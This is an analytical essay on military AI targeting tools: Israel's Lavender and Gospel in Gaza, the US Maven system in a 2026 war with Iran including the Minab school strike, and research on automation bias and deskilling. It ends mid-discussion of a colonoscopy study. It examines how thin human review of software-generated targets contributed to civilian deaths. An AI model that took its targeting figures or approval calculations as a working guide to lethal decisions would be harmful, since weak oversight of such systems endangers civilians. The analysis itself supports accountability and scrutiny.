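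Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, based on their similarity to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Three people told the Washington Post about a similar score. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise it, as could frequent changes of address or phone number.

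The IDF (2024) describe both tools more modestly, in a statement they were still updating in October 2026. They say Gospel suggests which objects an analyst should research, and Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence. The statement does not mention a score. But +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which, it reports, a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that compared people with known militants. His staff then ranked the results and set the threshold for attack, according to the magazine.

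### What officers say they checked

In earlier wars, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and staff could check a few dozen names individually. After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the army asked officers to treat the output much like an order and did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence.

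The only remaining check on alleged junior militants was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said each check took him about 20 seconds and he did dozens a day.

People often retell this account more broadly than the officers told it. One officer gave the figure of 20 seconds, which covers identifying junior suspects but not the estimate of civilian harm that came afterwards. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, which is the most people Lavender marked at any one time, not the number attacked. The number marked changed whenever staff moved the threshold. An article from the Lieber Institute presents this peak as a minimum, saying that Lavender generated at least 37,000 recommendations in six weeks.

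The officers also disagreed about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said the lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. These accounts are not enough to work out how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

The sources who spoke to the Washington Post described more varied practice. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre, and vetting a recommendation from either system took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction.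 Another person said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The IDF use both tools in intelligence work for targeting | IDF | Documented |
| Lavender scores people | Unnamed sources in both investigations | Unnamed sources; the IDF call it a database |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers, +972 Magazine | Disputed; the IDF deny that such a kill list exists |
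| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on a name | One officer, +972 Magazine | Disputed |
| Some reviewers checked only the target's sex | Officers in +972 Magazine, one person in the Washington Post | Disputed |
| The army accepted an error rate of about 10% | Officers, +972 Magazine | Unnamed officers; the IDF give no rate |
| The army cut two confirming sources to one | Two people, the Washington Post | Unnamed sources |
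| It allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, +972 Magazine; similar soldiers' testimony in the Washington Post | Disputed; the IDF say they assess each strike |

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of reviewers having only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Their only source is the Washington Post investigation, which partly supports this. The range it reports, three minutes to five hours, shows that 20 seconds was not the general rule. But it also reports that some soldiers checked only a target's sex and others checked nothing. A threshold chosen by commanders doesn't rule out hasty review either, because officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described both. Most likely, some recommendations got hours of work, while some names of alleged junior militants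 got seconds in the early weeks. How many fell into each group is unknown. The two investigations may also share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Much of the IDF's denial concerns their written procedure, under which a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. No one may rely on either tool alone. The IDF could be describing this procedure accurately even if officers in a busy target room ignored it or had permission to skip parts of it. The IDF also told +972 Magazine that they do examine each target individually, which directly contradicts the officers. But their published statement contains no review times, rejection rates or error rates that would let an outsider judge which account is right. Asked about a different Unit 8200 tool, the IDF told The Jerusalem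 Post that they could not give details of their methods. Soldiers who describe the technology without permission commit a crime, which is one reason the officers are anonymous.

### Which mistakes the check could catch

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a legal article by Wolf (2025), divides target verification into deciding who legally counts as a target, classifying people, and then identifying and locating them. The officers described errors in all three parts. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on data about employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Lavender also flagged militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name. According to B., the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or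 a stranger, and the army bombed the person who had it.

Listening to check that a target is male catches few of Lavender's errors. Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are militants and 100 are not, and that 20 of those 100 are women. The reviewer rejects the 20 women and approves the other 980 people, 80 of whom (about 8.2%) are not militants. Without any review, the figure would be 10%. More care during the 20-second check would not help, because a wrongly marked man and a militant both sound like men.

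The 10% figure is also uncertain. The sample apparently tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is a looser standard than membership of its military wing. If the people checking it used the same loose definition as the developers, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The sample could also only measure accuracy at the threshold in use when it was taken. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. If 90% of 10,000 high scorers are militants, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 people of whom only 60% are, accuracy over the whole list falls to 80%. RUSI found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use, and a review that checks only the target's sex would not supply the corrections.

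The next step, estimating civilian harm, also relied heavily on software. An intelligence officer told the Washington Post that, during a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast, used them to estimate how many people were in the district, and divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander. For example, an estimate of 240 people in a district of 1,000 residents gives 24% and a green light. But if half of those present are children without phones or people with flat batteries, the true number is 480. A district average also cannot show that a particular building is full. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

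### Three explanations for a short review

A reviewer may spend 20 seconds on a name because she trusts the system too much, because her orders have made the check a formality, or because her commanders now accept more error and more civilian deaths. The officers' testimony provides some evidence for each explanation.

B. said that staff checked Lavender's results at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time, which is a common way for complacency to develop. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. This is the closest the testimony comes to the "moral buffer" that some scholars suspect. His preference has some basis, since more vengeful personnel approved more strikes in the replica experiment. But grieving and angry people also chose Lavender's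 threshold and the number of civilians who could die, so the software at most kept their anger out of the choice of names.

Former officials told the Washington Post that senior commanders' intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or an analyst. Over-reliance on software is therefore a poor explanation for these commanders' behaviour, because they could not defer to a machine without knowing that it was the source. Nor could they apply the extra caution that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment, where they knew the source. The problem may grow as forces share more data, because a wrong label would reach everyone who uses it. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an IDF colonel says that during the 2026 war with Iran everyone from headquarters to the pilot used the same system and data.

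B.'s description of his work fits the explanation from orders better. He said that he added nothing except a stamp of approval, and the officers knew about the 10% error rate. B. seems to have known that his check was empty and to have had no instruction to do more, although people can know a system's error rate and still trust it too much. One person told the Washington Post that halving the checks was acceptable in war, and that the trouble began when staff sometimes cut them entirely. The central factual question is whether anybody ordered staff to do that, and the IDF says its rules never allowed it.

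The evidence of higher tolerance for harm is the most extensive. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army treated mistakes "statistically". Another defended accepting errors on junior militants, saying there was no time in war to investigate each one. By comparison, a US general who had helped run the campaign against Islamic State said that the campaign's limit for a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The army also applied looser limits when nobody doubted the target's identity. On 17 October 2023, before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, it bombed several buildings to kill the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal. A source said that the army had authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians.

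In the approval rule used earlier for the replica experiment, $q$ is the officer's estimate of the chance that the intelligence is right, and $H$ is the weight she gives to civilian harm. Too much trust in software makes $q$ too high, and a more permissive policy lowers $H$, but neither affects her decision if she is ordered to approve.

Investigators could therefore ask reviewers for their own estimate of $q$ before each approval, and insert some recommendations known to be false among the real ones. A reviewer who trusts the system too much would put a false target at 95% and approve it. One working under a permissive policy might correctly put it at 60% and approve it anyway, because the policy accepts 60%. A reviewer following orders might do the same, so investigators would also need the orders and their dates. Review logs would help too, because trust that grew through experience should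 shorten review times gradually and by different amounts for different officers, whereas an order should shorten them across a unit within a day or two. If targets of similar rank that human analysts had found without software received equally brief reviews, trust in software cannot be the main reason the reviews were brief.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Showing an analyst the evidence before the score, or teaching her where the system fails, may help if she trusts the system too much. It will do little for an officer who has been ordered not to open the evidence. She needs the two-source rule back, time to apply it and permission to refuse. If commanders have decided that a 60% chance is enough, or that 15 civilian deaths are acceptable when killing one junior militant, even a reviewer who trusts the system only as much as its accuracy warrants would approve the same targets, and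 only the commanders, their lawyers or their government can change those standards.

The evidence so far suggests that orders and permissive limits explain the short reviews better than misplaced trust does. However, most of this evidence comes from officers who have a reason to say that someone else made the decision.

Longer reviews would also have required qualified analysts. According to the Washington Post, Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists before the war and removed several leaders who resisted AI, although an internal audit found that some language software failed to interpret key slang. Hamas members often said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit. An analyst who cannot follow the original conversation cannot independently catch such a mistake, however much time she has.

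### Whether an abundance of lawful targets weakens restraint

Shereshevsky and Shany's shared concern about volume would remain even if every recommendation were correct and every strike lawful. Armies have spared lawful targets for moral and practical reasons as well as for lack of capacity, and software removes the capacity limit. Where hatred of the enemy has already weakened the other limits, an army can then destroy far more without breaking any rule.

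Shany and Shereshevsky also see the freedom to spare a lawful target as valuable in itself. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they oppose autonomous weapons even if these follow the rules better than people do, and in a shorter essay they stress the importance of choosing not to use force.

The argument holds in Gaza only if a shortage of targets was limiting the bombing, and there is decent evidence that at times it was. Two people told the Washington Post that the target bank ran low and that Gospel refilled it, so the campaign could continue without a break. B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

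Later, bombs seem to have become scarcer than targets. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army stopped bombing junior militants in their homes mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Another said that if a strike fell through, staff moved on to the next target, because 36,000 more were waiting. Staff under pressure still lowered the threshold for attack, even though the long list should have made it easier to object to a doubtful name, since the army lost almost nothing by rejecting one. A long list allows careful selection only if commanders want it.

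The available numbers do not show how much destruction the software caused. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the army, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel found 100 a day. At that rate, it would have found about 2,600 targets between 7 October and 2 November 2023, when the army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000. Either Gospel had become far faster, or the 12,000 included many targets that the army already had. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that the army had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December.

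The army already had Gospel during the 11-day war in 2021. At Kohavi's rate of 100 a day, it would have produced 1,100 new targets in that war, but a Unit 8200 commander said that data science had helped the army hit 450. The software was newer then, and the two figures may not count the same things. Still, having plenty of targets did not by itself lead to bombing on the scale of 2023.

According to +972 Magazine, the army first decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, then turned to automation because it could not identify them all by hand. Without the software, it might have bombed less, or it might have chosen targets more crudely. B. recalled that the army destroyed four buildings when it knew that its target was in one of them, and another source described toppling evacuated high-rises for "deterrence". +972 Magazine's earlier investigation of Gospel, *A mass assassination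 factory*, also lists wider authority to bomb and looser casualty limits alongside the software as causes of the destruction. Numerical thinking about targets did not begin with AI either, and *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces it back to the Vietnam War.

The evidence from Gaza supports a weaker version of the argument, that an abundance of targets removes an obstacle for an army that already wants to strike more. It cannot test the original version, because the officers describe many wrong targets and civilian losses that may have been unlawful. Shereshevsky accepts that nobody yet knows whether an army without such software would cause much less destruction in a similar war.

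Shereshevsky suggests that the law might presume a software-assisted strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. This would address a gap in the present test, which weighs each strike separately and sets no limit on the total. If the army may accept five civilian deaths per target, it may accept up to 500 across 100 targets and up to 50,000 across 10,000. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and that defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians. A fixed number could also turn into an allowance, as the officers say it did when the army told them how many civilians they could kill with each junior militant. And a court could apply the rule only if the records showed which strikes had begun with software. Unit 8200's reports to its senior commanders reportedly left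 that out.

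## Maven in the 2026 war with Iran: speed and the options a commander never sees

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US staffs prepared the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence on one map, suggests targets and ranks them. One of the strikes on the first morning destroyed a school. The dispute over Gaza was mostly about how long reviewers spent on each name. For the Iran campaign, critics and officials have also asked what the software and its databases left out before human review began.

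### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts review drone video. Google, an early contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. The fullest public description of the current software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

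US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a box and the software lists the weapons that could hit the target, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A large language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war, summarises documents and answers questions in ordinary English.

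During the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists people have compiled over decades. Both accounts can be true, because Maven can rank a site that an analyst entered years earlier.

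Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could reduce work that takes hours or days to seconds. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise covers who gives the order, but not what that person sees beforehand or how long they have to review it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

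### The claims about speed and staff

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready and how many targets the staff has already prepared. The Israeli military said Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" building their target lists before the war. The staff therefore did not have to find and approve all 1,000 targets in a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

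The best-known claim about how many staff Maven needs comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. It does not report how many wrong targets either cell approved. The general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the practice targets put no civilians at risk. CSIS repeats the comparison and writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no measurement of either.

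Army leaders also told Probasco's team that they next hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At that pace, a cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 1.2 minutes of one person's time for each decision, while the older cell of 2,000 would have had two hours.

### Minutes for each recommendation

Nobody has published the number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran war, so an invented case has to serve. Ten reviewers work twelve hours on 1,000 recommendations. They have

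$$\frac{10 \times 12 \times 60}{1{,}000} = 7.2 \text{ minutes}$$

for each one, and 3.6 minutes if two people must check every recommendation. At the later US pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, the same ten people would have between 14 and 24 minutes for each target. They would have less in practice, because they would also have to review the recommendations that they rejected.

Requiring two people to check every recommendation can help less than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of wrong recommendations when given 7.2 minutes for each, and 60% when given 3.6 minutes. If two reviewers split the 7.2 minutes and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, slightly fewer than one reviewer using the full time. If both read the same file and are misled by the same mistakes, they will together miss 60%, more than the single slower reviewer.

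The ten reviewers could reach that average by spending three minutes on each of 900 easy cases and 45 minutes on each of the remaining 100. This is sensible as long as they can tell which cases are hard. A building inside a known naval base, on file for years as a military site, would look like an easy case.

Much more time is available for targets chosen before a war. With two weeks, the same ten people would have about 100 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. One dispute in the case of the school is how much of that time the US staff had.

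### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, about an hour after the bombing began. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. Reuters had not independently confirmed the toll when it published *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

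The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that by about 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separating it from the base. Images from 2018 onwards also show brightly painted walls. The school's website had photographs of its pupils.

Within a week of the strike, US investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The preliminary inquiry pointed to an intelligence error. Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. The Washington Post's sources were less sure what the planners thought they were hitting.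 One said the building was recorded as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of a nearby arms depot on the target list but could not say whether the missiles had hit the wrong building.

Reports suggest that people misclassified the school as a military site and that Maven then helped make it a priority target. Albergotti's sources blame people for the original mistake, because analysts had classified the compound as military and nobody corrected the entry when part of it became a school. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven while it was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Nobody has shown that the site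 would have escaped attack without Maven, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list anyway.

The same officials said that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

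Even if the officials are right, this is a poor example of automation bias, because no published account describes a reviewer who saw the painted walls and approved the strike anyway. The reported behaviour is closer to an omission error, since people may have failed to look for old data because no alert appeared. They would then have been relying on a check that Maven may not have performed. But the officials spoke of "some" personnel and did not say whether those people handled the school's file. The officials also blamed the rush to finish the target list and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm.

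The inquiry could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released the findings. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. UN investigators concluded the same month that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.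 A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. That period would not have begun by October if, as a Pentagon official said that month, the investigation was still ongoing.

### What review would have caught the old entry

More time to review the same file would probably not have saved the school. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, and sees a recent picture of a building in the right place, has little reason to object. Somebody had to consult a source outside the file, or ask how old the claim about the Guard was, to find the mistake.

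Reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But a reviewer who doesn't have the older image may see no reason to suspect a change, and so may not ask for the comparison. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers requested one for Minab.

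A force could instead compare images for every entry above a certain age. If one comparison takes an analyst ten minutes, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or a day and a half for ten analysts working twelve-hour shifts. That is a small part of the time spent on the lists. But three people familiar with US vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again, given the speed and scale of the operation. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had cut hours of work on the lists to minutes.

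A US analyst recorded changes at the Minab site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An agency is responsible for keeping each entry in that database up to date. For Minab it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a person who spoke to The Washington Post, and the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them. A rule that suspends an old entry until the responsible agency reconfirms it would not depend on anyone noticing a problem. An internet search might also have revealed the school, since a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

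Software is well suited to several of these checks. After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the claim is unverified, and how many anomalies the function missed is unknown. If staff trusted Maven to find old data before it had this function, they may trust it even more now. They need to know which kinds of error the function looks for and how often it misses them.

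### Options that disappear before the choice

Six weeks before the war, Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argued in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that most discussion of these systems starts too late in the process. In his view, the software has its largest effect before a commander weighs any options, because it determines which ones reach him. "What the model elevates becomes the decision", he writes, and the commander never sees what it filters out.

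Suppose a commander sees two possible targets on his screen, the warehouse at the edge of the village and a bridge. The evidence for the bridge is better, but he chooses the warehouse because the software gives it a higher score. This is automation bias, because he saw the better option and discounted it. In Talbert's case, the bridge falls below the software's cut-off, so the screen shows only the warehouse. However carefully the commander studies the warehouse, he never gets to choose between the two targets. An experimenter who measured how often he followed bad advice would not detect this problem.

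Training a commander to be sceptical may help if he can see the alternatives, but it helps much less if he has to guess what is missing. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show rival explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in its output, even if this takes more time.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, Maven ranks weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Every item on such a list is a way of striking, so the ranking leaves out the option of watching the warehouse for longer, even when the program works correctly. A commander can still decide to wait, but he has to think of it himself. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a separate policy adviser answers whether it should.

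Talbert gives limited evidence for his argument. As an illustration, not proof, he describes an exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's cameras for a role-player. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst found him only because another sensor suggested that he had left, prompting the analyst to rewind the footage and recognise his uneven walk. Talbert contrasts this with the Patriot shootdowns, where he says the crews could see the contradicting cues. However, the crew that fired on the Tornado had few such cues to see.

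The Minab strike partly supports his argument. The people who approved it apparently never learned that the building might be a school, so they could not weigh that possibility. But the information was missing because two databases were not connected and nobody updated an entry. Both failures could have happened with paper files. No published account describes which alternatives Maven showed the commander that day, or whether it left any out.

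### Whether software filters worse than a staff does

Commanders have never seen every option. A staff officer who brings three plans to a meeting has already rejected others, and the "cut line" in US doctrine exists to keep most candidate targets from reaching the commander. Analysts also lack the time to review everything that is collected. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded video around the clock, some of which nobody watched. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Any assessment of whether Maven hides options has to compare it with these earlier limits, and some of what Maven shows would otherwise have gone unseen.

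Faster processing can also free time for thought. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. In a twelve-hour shift, 3% is about 22 minutes. If an analyst used to complete one target per shift and software now does all the collecting, she can handle about 33 targets per shift before she has less time to analyse each one than she used to. With ten targets she has 72 minutes for each, and with 100 she has 7.2.

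Cukor's percentages were partly a figure of speech, but the calculation shows that his argument depends on whether commanders use the time the software saves for deliberation or for more targets. In Iran they seem to have chosen more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. Talbert himself thinks that AI can improve judgement if institutions reward people for using it, and he accepts machine speed in missile defence, where a few seconds can determine who survives.

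Twenty staff officers discard different options for different reasons, and a commander can ask any of them what she left out. If the whole force instead relies on software with one ranking rule, a flaw in that rule removes the same kind of option everywhere, which should worry a commander. However, a program can keep an exact list of what it discarded, which no officer can do from memory.

### Records that could test the two claims

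That list would be the best evidence on Talbert's claim. A force would need to save every candidate the software considered, along with its score, the version of the ranking rule and a copy of the commander's screen. Independent staff could then judge whether any of a random sample of the discarded options was better than the strike that went ahead. If they seldom found a better one, the filter would be working well. If they often did, they could check whether it had been on the commander's screen, which would distinguish automation bias from the triage trap. In an exercise, the force could also give half of its commanders the ranked list and the other half a wider set of options, including waiting, then compare their choices.

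To test whether faster processing leaves more time for judgement, investigators would need to know how many targets each reviewer handled, and how many minutes each spent with the evidence open, before and after Maven arrived. They should also count rejections and requests for another look. If reviews became longer but what people rejected did not change, that would suggest the extra time achieved little, unless the recommendations had also become more accurate.

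Investigators would also need to know what each strike hit. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Outsiders have begun checking older strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. To say more about cause, a researcher would have to know which strikes used the software and what rules the commanders were following.

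## Whether attention and skill decline with months of use

Critics predict that analysts who use targeting software for months will check its recommendations less often, get worse at reading raw video and judge civilian deaths less carefully. Hour-long experiments cannot show a decline over months, and in the accounts from Gaza and Iran any decline is hard to separate from the effects of orders and deadlines. Research outside the military shows that attention can slip within half an hour. The evidence on skill is weaker, and the predicted decline in moral judgement is supported only by argument.

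### How attention slips

In a 1993 experiment, 40 people flew a simple computer flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. Its detection rate stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

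Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that, after about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the result suggests that consistency itself, and not only high accuracy, made people less attentive. But people whose only task was monitoring caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

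In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this account, an analyst who also answers calls and writes reports would be at greater risk than one who only reviews recommendations.

Medical research gives some reason to doubt the second half of that prediction. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. The effort of checking may explain the difference. A person can tell at a glance whether a gauge is out of range, but a scan or a night-time drone video takes work to read, and people can skimp on that work even when they have nothing else to do.

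Doctors also seem to look less carefully when they have help or expect it. In one experiment, doctors' eyes moved less during bowel examinations when software marked suspicious spots. In another, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

Long experience in a job does not reliably protect people from errors when they use automated aids. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. They also cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level less accurate, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Neither study compared people who had used the same tool for different lengths of time, which is the comparison a military force would need.

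### When errors become rare

Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Improving a targeting system makes its errors rarer, so the ones that remain may be harder to catch.

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and an analyst reviews 20 recommendations a day. She will see a wrong one about once every five working days, or ten times in 1,000 recommendations. If she catches three, the other seven go ahead. Unless somebody inspects the sites and tells her what was there, she will remember those seven as correct, and the system will seem to her to have been right 997 times in 1,000.

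More generally, let $p$ be the system's accuracy and $w$ the share of its wrong recommendations that she approves. If she never learns about the errors she missed, and rejects nothing that was right, the accuracy she appears to see is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-w)$$

An analyst who checks the system's output less catches fewer of its errors, so the system seems more accurate to her and she has reason to check even less. If the system is right 90% of the time and she catches one in ten of its errors, it will appear to be right 99% of the time. She would see the same record if the system were right 99% of the time and she caught every error, so she cannot tell from her own experience which system she is using.

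A more accurate system can still be worth having even if people check it less. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 recommendations.

| System's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer misses | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 94% | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Improving the system's accuracy from 90% to 94% slightly increases the number of wrong approvals, because the reviewer's attention falls faster than the number of errors. Improving it to 99% cuts wrong approvals by four-fifths, even though she now catches almost no errors. If a reviewer missed half the errors at 90% accuracy, she wrongly approved 5% of all recommendations, so any system above 95% must reduce wrong approvals even if she misses every error.

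The gain may not last, however. If the force uses the 99% system to produce 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, the inattentive reviewer approves 90 wrong ones. She also approves 90 wrong ones out of 1,000 if the enemy changes its habits and accuracy drops back to 90%. She would get some warning of that drop, because she would catch an error about every five working days instead of every 50, but she would still approve nine wrong recommendations for each one she caught.

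### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, as part of a trial of AI in cancer screening. The software then ran on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared diagnostic examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The comparison left out the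 first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

| | Before, no software | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

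Detection without the software fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' sex, whether they were 60 or older, and whether they had alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

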